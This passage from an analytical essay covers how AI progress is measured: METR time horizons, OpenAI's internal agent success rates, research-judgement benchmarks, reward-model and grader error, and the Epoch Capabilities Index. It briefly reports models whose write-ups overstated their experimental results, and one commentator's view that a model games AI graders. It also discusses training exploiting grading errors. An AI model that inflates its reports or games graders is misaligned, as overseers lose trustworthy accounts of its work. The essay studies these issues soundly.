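METR did not conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents it tested dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tested agents also had no chance to respond to comments, whereas human programmers often revise a change several times before a maintainer accepts it. With comments, the agents might have had many more repairs accepted, but a person would have had to write them. According to the daily.dev summary, there is also weaker evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates improved more slowly than test scores. If so, SWE-bench overstated how fast agents were improving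 as well as how good they were.

### How METR computes a time horizon

A percentage on SWE-bench is hard to relate to a working day. METR tries to address this with its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR calculates it.

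METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt. METR first times software engineers on the tasks, typically collecting about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

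Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is a task's human time in minutes and p is the system's chance of success, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects how capable the system is, and β says how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. For example, let α be 4.79 and β be 0.693. Each doubling of the task length then halves the odds:

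| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | Even | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This system has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes.

A system with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks mostly succeeds every time on some of them and fails every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a system attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Trying again after a failure therefore often won't help.

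METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might be much faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system can replace someone for two hours.

### The trend and its critics

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Horizons grow a little over threefold in a year at the historical rate and tenfold at the newest rate.

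The acceleration may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures that focus on those two fields, where companies can train models on problems whose answers a program can check. METR's update also includes tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at those than at coding.

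METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

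This mainly affects older systems, whose horizons fell in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each system's ability without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's. METR's chart therefore seems to rank systems well and track their progress on these tasks, even if the hours can't be taken quite literally.

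The human times are less certain. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR's testers were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and that they could use language models on one group of tasks. This help would shorten the recorded times and lower the AI systems' time horizons.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical engineers, by about as much as individual engineers differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail.

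One possible bias could also change the trend. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, the times for long tasks are too short, and the newest systems' horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Contamination is a problem for METR's tasks too. Some are ordinary exercises, such as training a classifier, that resemble much public code. If this raised every system's success by a similar amount, it would inflate the horizons but leave the doubling time unchanged. It would distort the trend only if newer systems benefited more, for example because they had trained on more code.

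There were also few long tasks until recently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new version gave tighter estimates, but it doesn't independently confirm the old one, since *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) finds that the two share 155 tasks. METR's November update adds much longer tasks and estimates how long people would need for them. Those estimates now matter more because the best systems' horizons depend on them.

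### The work that OpenAI's researchers delegate

METR's staff chose its tasks partly because a program could score them. OpenAI has published figures on tasks that its own researchers gave to coding agents during their work, most recently in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

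These are estimates too. For an earlier report, published in September, OpenAI used an AI system to classify the outcomes and estimate how long the tasks would take a person, and it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI has since updated its method. The September report also found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The unaided success rate therefore understates how much work people and agents finish together.

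Success varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

The amount of relevant data, the cost of a trial and the amount of context a task requires seem to matter here at least as much as whether anyone can check the answer. Inference code is fairly easy to check, since a program can measure how fast it runs and compare its output with the old version's. However, much of it is private and written for particular chips, so models have trained on fewer examples. A full test may need a lot of expensive hardware, and a change has to work with many other parts of a large system. Monitoring a run, by contrast, provides a constant stream of measurements, and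 the agent only has to notice a problem.

Two kinds of work are too few to separate these features, and the 79% may overstate the agents' ability. If most training runs are healthy most of the time, an agent that always reports "no problem" will usually be right. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter than software engineering tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says the agents stumble on "core software engineering", but that label is too broad for such specialised code.

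The agents are evidently useful despite their failures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answer makes sense if trying an agent takes a researcher little time and a failed attempt does little harm.

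### What staff choose to delegate

OpenAI's tasks are closer to real work than METR's, but they aren't a random sample of it either. Researchers choose what to give an agent, and their choices change as they learn what agents can do. OpenAI's September report found that very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI's internal data therefore also leave out most of the work that is hardest to check.

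A change in what people delegate can hide progress or exaggerate it. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones, and three quarters of the tasks they receive are routine. Their overall success rate is 65%. Later they improve to 90% and 30%, so researchers start delegating equal numbers of both kinds. The overall rate falls to 60%, although the agents have improved on both kinds of task. If researchers instead learned to avoid the tasks on which agents fail, the overall rate would rise without any improvement in the agents.

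Some evidence suggests that people now give coding agents more ambitious tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users of OpenAI's coding tool who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI groups tasks by how long they would take a person, which accounts for tasks getting longer but not for tasks of the same length getting vaguer or less familiar. OpenAI cautions that its figures do not isolate changes in the agents' abilities.

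### Naam's comparison

The technology writer Ramez Naam compares such internal data with forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). The forecasts are METR-style horizons converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, the projected horizon for the same models is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as the one Naam derives from Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. The horizons projected in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

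Naam also gives a projection of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's published bands allow a rough check. The table below shows the results of fitting METR's curve to each month's two success rates. This treats every task in a band as taking the band's geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours.

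| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. It relies on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either band, and it would be 24 minutes if success on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%. Even 24 minutes is far below the six or seven hours that Naam's ratio of 33 implies for the projection.

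Naam concludes that AI is improving far more slowly on real work than forecast, but the table also shows that this conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 80%. The 80% horizon barely moved, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is not far from METR's 3.6 months.

Naam lists three objections to the comparison, the first being that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. Converting a general index into hours adds error, and so do METR's human times. But even if timing errors had inflated the projection by the factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler's analysis, the ratio would still be about 14, and the conversion would have to be badly wrong to account for the rest.

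Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could affect the ratio of 133, which uses a projection for the best models from any company. It can't explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's internal results with projections for the same models. Outsiders also can't easily tell how far ahead Anthropic is. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

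The third objection, that some tasks are impossible, is more serious. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to make an idea work that never could. If 20% of delegated tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80% of them. A smaller share would still lower the 80% horizon sharply. The agent in the earlier example had an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and a 50% horizon of two hours. If 15% of its tasks were impossible, it would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would drop to 7.5 minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall only to 84 minutes. This could explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly moved while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

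Staff's choice of what to delegate probably doesn't explain the size of the gap. If they mostly pick tasks they expect an agent to manage, the internal horizons are overestimated and the true gap is wider. Their choices are a bigger problem for Naam's claim about slow growth, because delegating harder tasks over time would hold down the success rates.

### How much of the gap comes from automatic scoring

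The merge study gives a rough idea of how much automatic scoring overstates an agent's success. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 80% of tasks, but maintainers would accept only half of those repairs, or 40% of the total. Its odds of success fall by a factor of six, from 4:1 to 2:3. On the curve in the worked example, that is equivalent to a horizon one sixth as long. A factor of six is about half of the 33-fold gap on a multiplicative scale, since 6 × 6 is 36.

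Automatic scoring also affects which tasks get into a benchmark. Designers need tasks with clear instructions and a known way to succeed, so they leave out most of the impossible ones. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, leaving them out would account for another factor of four at 80% success. The two effects together make a factor of 24, so selecting tasks that a program can score could plausibly explain most of Naam's gap.

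These numbers are rough. The merge study tested older agents, nobody outside the companies knows what share of delegated tasks is impossible, and OpenAI's classifier may be more lenient than a project's maintainers. Apart from scoring, the time estimates may not be comparable, because METR's hours are those of a newcomer to the project, while OpenAI's may assume a researcher who already knows the code. If a newcomer would take three times as long, that alone would reduce the ratio from 33 to 11.

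Together, all three factors at these sizes would produce a gap of about 72, more than twice the one Naam found. Some of them must therefore be smaller, or something must offset them, such as researchers choosing tasks on which they expect agents to succeed. The low success rate on inference code, which is relatively easy to test, suggests that part of the gap would remain even if companies could score all their work automatically.

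## Research judgement: tasks with slow or disputed feedback

A program can test a repair to existing code in minutes, but it can't test whether a research question is worth a year's work. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, by Trehan and Chopra (2026), points out that in open-ended research, people pick a direction before they have a goal that anyone can check. Researchers call the skill of choosing well research taste, which *IdeaTaste* (2026) defines as judging what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try.

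### Why there is little to train on

Suppose a laboratory must choose between two projects that would each take three months. It learns nothing about its choice until the project ends, and then it learns only how that project went. If the project fails, the other might have failed too. DeepSeek's model made about 5.3 million attempts at mathematics questions during training. The same number of three-month projects would take more than a million years of work.

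Asking experts is faster, but they often disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, a benchmark from August 2026, had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals from 1 to 5. When the researchers judged alone, their preference between two proposals matched another researcher's only 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. If one proposal really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability q, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

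agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% gives a q of about 0.62. A majority vote would then need about 27 experts to be right 90% of the time. These researchers spent about six minutes on each proposal, so one reliable answer would take more than five hours of expert time. It may take even longer, because adding more experts doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

*9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* argues that "hard to verify" covers several different problems. One commenter expects AI to automate tasks that merely take a lot of resources to check much sooner than the others. For example, testing a new training method might take a week of computing but gives a clear result, whereas no amount of computing will settle whether a philosophical argument is good.

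### Research with a number to improve

AI systems can do well at research when they can measure their progress with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten faults in a small model, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and used benchmark scores to improve the method. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and starting the agents from human ideas did not help. The researchers had at most eight hours each, so the study doesn't show how the agents would compare with people who had months.

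In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a harder test in which a clear score wasn't enough for the models to succeed. Two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but didn't fully solve the task. Perhaps Chen's agents could succeed by adapting known techniques, while Epoch's task required a newer idea.

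In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) notes that people must still decide which measures are worth improving, and that some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a number. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

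### METR's judgement tasks and LMCA

Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks in METR's November 2026 update that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, but they now rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can be competent without being one METR would use. Because the ratings are verbal, they show improvement but not how fast it is.

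In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) benchmark, because it included LMCA in its September tests of Opus 5.5. If so, METR's finding and the LMCA results below are not independent evidence.

Redwood Research's LMCA benchmark contains more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and a model each score the arguments, and the benchmark compares their scores. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports that models have improved rapidly and steadily over the past three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd sees similar progress on another Redwood test, in which models comment on research notes and people grade the comments.

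LMCA uses the experts' scores as the right answers, so it has the same limit as ImageNet's labels and can't show whether a model has become better than the experts.

Two tasks are few for measuring a trend. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Choosing between research proposals

Baig and colleagues took more care than most to find questions with defensible answers. They started from 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have prompted them. Opus then wrote 135 new proposals answering 45 such questions. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

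| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped mainly by showing researchers which of their opinions they could be sure of. Baig and colleagues therefore used only opinions that researchers held strongly after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

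Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with the answer 60% of the time. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and if all 19 had guessed, the highest score would have reached about 60% nearly half the time. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it thought for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

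Its mistakes also followed a pattern. According to an online post about *TASTE*, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the overall 60% was measured the same way, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. On pairs that answered the same question, models often chose the proposal that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 points. Part of the low score therefore comes from misunderstanding the task, which developers may be able to fix fairly easily.

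Newer models have not clearly done better. Sarah Wang reran TASTE in November 2026 and found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*).

The models were also held to a harder standard than one researcher working alone. In the discussion of the post, one of the benchmark's creators accepted that the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked to each other, while the models had no such discussion. The creator expects a good reasoning model to make up for this by thinking for longer.

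*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports a more favourable result on a different benchmark with a similar name, TASTE-BENCH, in which models choose between two options at decision points in long research and engineering tasks. A model gets credit only if it picks the right option in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 59.7%. Because of the stricter scoring, this is a stronger result than Fable 5's, even though the percentage is no higher. On TASTE, GPT-5.6 Sol's score was within the range of guessing, so a model can seem to have good taste on one benchmark and none on another.

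### Ideas of the models' own

Research taste includes coming up with ideas as well as judging other people's proposals. *IdeaTaste* tests whether models can generate such ideas. Six models read the literature in four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what the same communities published in 2026. The proposals addressed similar problems and used similar methods to the published work, but rarely contained the concrete approaches that people went on to use.

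Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared, rather than treating them as opportunities that everyone had overlooked. They rated AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. These ratings are still predictions, because nobody carried out the AI proposals.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found almost the reverse in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The results may differ because the two papers measure success differently. In *IdeaTaste*, a model scores well on directions if it finds those a whole community is working on, while Hall and Myers compared models' questions with those of one exceptional researcher.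 Study design also has many written rules that a model can learn, such as how to choose a comparison group.

### Training without an answer key

Companies can still train on such tasks if they find a substitute for the answer key. One is human preference. Raters choose between two answers many times, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

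If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a two-point lead. The main model then learns by trial and error, using these scores as its reward.

The reward model can learn only from the raters' choices. If experts agree 53% of the time, those choices depend little on quality and perhaps more on personal habits. Baig and colleagues saw signs of this when they gave models examples of the researchers' preferences. The examples helped some models but not others, and the models' explanations were often based on the techniques a particular researcher liked. Similarly, ImageNet classifiers learned which object the labellers tended to name.

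A rubric is an expert's list of criteria for good work, such as two points for a clear hypothesis, two for a suitable control group and one for a backup plan. A grading model awards the points, and the total replaces the right-or-wrong score used in mathematics. This is much cheaper than asking experts to judge every attempt. It works best when an expert can list most of what makes the work good, but in this example a careful plan for a pointless study would get all five points.

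A grader's mistakes matter more in training than in an ordinary test, because training favours whatever scores well. Suppose the grader's score is the true quality of an answer plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. If a company picks the answers with the highest scores, the real share of the apparent gain in quality is

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

Half of the measured gain is real if quality and grading error have the same standard deviation, but only a fifth is real if the error's standard deviation is twice as large. Training can make this worse, because a model can learn to exploit a consistent grading error, such as a preference for confident writing, every time.

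Model graders seem to have such errors. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that current models are persistently too optimistic about whether the methods in machine learning proposals are sound, so as graders they would tend to reward weak ideas. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but training against an imperfect grader would tend to produce that behaviour.

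Human graders have the same problem. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* warns against training AI to produce safety research that looks good to human evaluators. If the research is about systems more capable than people, a mistake in it may not show until someone builds such a system, and by then it may be too late to correct it.

### Ord and Todd on slower progress

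In June 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord predicted that AI would improve less at skills nobody can check than at checkable ones, and would level off at a lower level. In December Todd replied to the general claim that AI is improving only at checkable tasks. He thinks people confuse AI being worse at something with AI not improving at it, and that harder-to-check skills are only a couple of years behind. He acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

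AI has improved on tasks with slow or disputed feedback, which would count against Ord's prediction if he had meant almost no progress. METR's ratings of evaluation design rose within a year, and LMCA scores have risen for three years. Todd also cites a benchmark of realistic legal tasks on which GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. But Ord expected smaller gains, and there is some support for that. Epoch AI found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics. In November, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. TASTE found no clear improvement among models released between October 2025 and August 2026, although its 92 pairs are too few to detect a small one.

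These results don't show whether such skills will level off at a lower point. LMCA scores are still rising, so nobody can tell where they will level off. TASTE scores are flat but near chance, which could mean that models haven't started improving yet.

Some of Todd's evidence is weaker than it looks. He notes that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026 and that books with substantial AI-written text now bring in about 10% of book revenue. Those figures show that people find AI useful or cheap, but are weaker evidence of good judgement. He also cites *TasteVal* (2026), in which models design experiments to improve a measurable result, and models with better taste need less computing to reach the same performance. Hall and Myers mention an analysis which found that this kind of taste had doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. This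 progress is impressive, but it is on research tasks that can be scored.

Todd's most optimistic case is that researchers will find much more efficient learning algorithms, perhaps within a year, because progress in that search can be checked. Epoch's October test was a small version of the search, and the models did badly. Those models were not the newest even then, so the result is only moderate evidence against Todd's timetable.

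The two positions are closer than they sound, because a short delay can be a very large gap when progress is fast. At METR's latest pace, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a skill that is two years behind would be behind by a factor of

2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100

in the length of task. By the same arithmetic, the 33-fold gap that Naam found between forecasts and OpenAI's internal work is a delay of about 18 months. But this conversion assumes that the slower skill is on the same exponential path. OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly moved between March and October, so for reliable work that assumption may be wrong.

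The way people measure progress can also hide it. For *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, one researcher asked 12 models released over three years to reproduce the same piece of research. Measuring in finer steps showed that an ability that seemed to appear suddenly had been improving steadily. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so the task itself would have looked impossible to verify. This is only one task, but it is a good reason not to read too much into METR's finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful, since that finding doesn't show whether the designs were hopeless or close to useful.

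### Does checkable training carry over?

Todd's forecast depends partly on transfer, meaning that training on checkable tasks also improves performance on others. He says this happens, but one of TASTE's creators is less sure, even about transfer from one hard-to-check research benchmark to another. The creator argues that models would probably be much stronger by now if transfer were easy.

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 experiment with arithmetic word problems gives limited evidence of transfer. Reinforcement learning on problems with one kind of story improved performance on another kind only if the pretraining data had included enough of the second kind. If larger models behave similarly, training a model on mathematics may improve its research judgement only if its pretraining data included a lot about how researchers make decisions. Both kinds of story had checkable answers, however, so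 transfer to a task without them could be harder.

Transfer may be limited even within programming. Epoch AI found that progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning tasks that models attempt without outside tools. Epoch suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that set-up. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

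GPT-6.2 Astra is also some evidence that skill at questions with definite answers doesn't transfer easily to research judgement. It scores extremely well on such questions but did worse than chance on TASTE. One model's result on one small benchmark can't settle the matter, and different training might have improved its judgement without making it worse at mathematics.

A more direct test would be to give one of two copies of a model much more training on mathematics and code, then compare both copies on LMCA, TASTE and new tasks of the same kind that nobody had used to tune the training. If the extra training helped on all of them, Todd's forecast would become much more plausible. If it helped only with mathematics and code, companies would need separate training for each kind of judgement, and graders good enough to support that training.

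### What these tests leave out

Every benchmark in this section converts judgement into something that can be scored, and loses part of it in doing so. *TastyBench* measured taste by how well models predict how quickly papers gather citations, which its creators suspect is a poor substitute. A fashionable paper can gather citations faster than an important one. Trehan and Chopra compared models' choices with the future directions that authors had named in their papers, but declined to treat the authors' choices as correct.

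Baig and colleagues' filters make TASTE more reliable, but they also remove the hardest choices. After discussion, researchers felt strongly confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons within the same question. A laboratory often has to choose between proposals its experts are unsure about, and a model could match the experts on the clear cases and still not help with the unclear ones. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* compares the general preference for tidy benchmark tasks to searching under a streetlight.

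Tests based on agreement may also penalise the best judgement. In *IdeaTaste*, an idea ahead of its field would match few papers from the following year, and experts might give it low scores too. To find out whether it was good, someone would have to fund both that idea and the one the experts preferred, then compare the results years later.

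## Do scores on many benchmarks measure one general ability?

No single benchmark can represent AI as a whole, so forecasters often combine many of them and hope that the oddities of each will cancel out. Averaging removes most of the random error but not a bias that the benchmarks share, and the way people choose benchmarks can easily introduce such a bias.

### A worked example of selection

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and AI systems gain 5 points a year on all of them through general progress. Twenty of the tasks are tractable, and systems gain a further 20 points a year on those. The true average gain is

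(80 × 5 + 20 × 25) / 100 = 9 points a year

Researchers don't measure all 100 tasks. They measure 20, and they prefer tractable ones.

| Tasks measured | Tractable tasks among them | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20 | 9 points |
| 20 benchmarks, early on | 10 | 15 points |
| 20 benchmarks, later | 15 | 20 points |

The later set gives a rate more than double the true one. The change from the early set to the later one is arguably more misleading, because a chart would show progress speeding up by a third when researchers had only changed what they focused on.

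A forecaster who knew which tasks were tractable could correct for this by weighting each group by its share of all tasks, which gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9. But nobody has a list of all tasks, and people often find out that a task is tractable only after someone has worked on it. Computer vision research is concentrated on a few datasets, which suggests that attention in practice can be at least as uneven as in the example.

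### Harder replacements

The choice of benchmarks can also hide progress. When scores on a benchmark get close to the maximum, researchers build a harder one and usually check that current models do badly on it. Suppose the best model averages 70% on 20 benchmarks, and researchers replace five on which it scores 95% with five on which it scores 5%. The same model's average drops to 47.5%, a larger change than a year of measured gains in the example above.

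Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes classic benchmarks as sets of text-only questions that are easy to grade, take little time, and give human experts an advantage over AI. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, lasted unusually long but is now saturated. Epoch recommends dropping one of these four conditions, for example by adding images or making the tasks longer. Such benchmarks would contain fewer of the kinds of tasks that models have already mastered, so measured progress could slow for that reason alone.

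METR has had the same trouble with its time horizons. It enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. One remedy is to test some of the same models on both the old and new tasks. METR did this for models from 2023 onwards and kept the original estimates for the oldest models. The doubling time for the whole period was 196 days with either set.

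### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies that remedy to many benchmarks at once. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, it combines 41 benchmarks and works out which are harder from the scores of models tested on more than one. The method comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who sat different exams.

Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

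score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. A rise of ten percentage points can therefore represent much more progress on one benchmark than on another.

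The formula also allows for old benchmarks being replaced by harder ones. Suppose a model with a capability of 150 scores 90% on an old benchmark and 10% on its replacement, and both have a slope of 0.1. A score of 90% means the model's capability is ln 9 / 0.1 ≈ 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 10% means it is 22 points below. The old benchmark's difficulty is therefore about 128 and the new one's about 172. The model's capability stays at 150, whereas a simple average of its scores would fall sharply when the new benchmark replaced the old one.

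Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a range of uncertainty for each. The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks and may publish only their flattering scores. It runs some tests itself to reduce selective reporting. It also thinks developers of open-weight models may tune more aggressively, in which case the index understates how far those models trail the leaders. But the index can't correct for a shortage of intractable tasks, because it only compares existing benchmarks. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, "unsaturated, and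 widely used", and the preference for widely used benchmarks favours tasks researchers already study.

### What the common factor explains

One number can summarise many benchmarks because models tend to rank similarly on all of them. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The correlation is nearly as high between benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as between those from the same field (0.79), although Epoch reverses these two figures elsewhere in its explanation.

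Factor analysis and the closely related principal component analysis look for a weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If n benchmarks all correlate with each other equally, at r, the best single sum captures a share of

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With 17 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, one factor explains 75% of the variation in scores. Published results are similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79.4%. Both papers compared their factors with those in random data, and in each only the first factor was larger than chance would produce. When people take a range of mental tests, one factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores.

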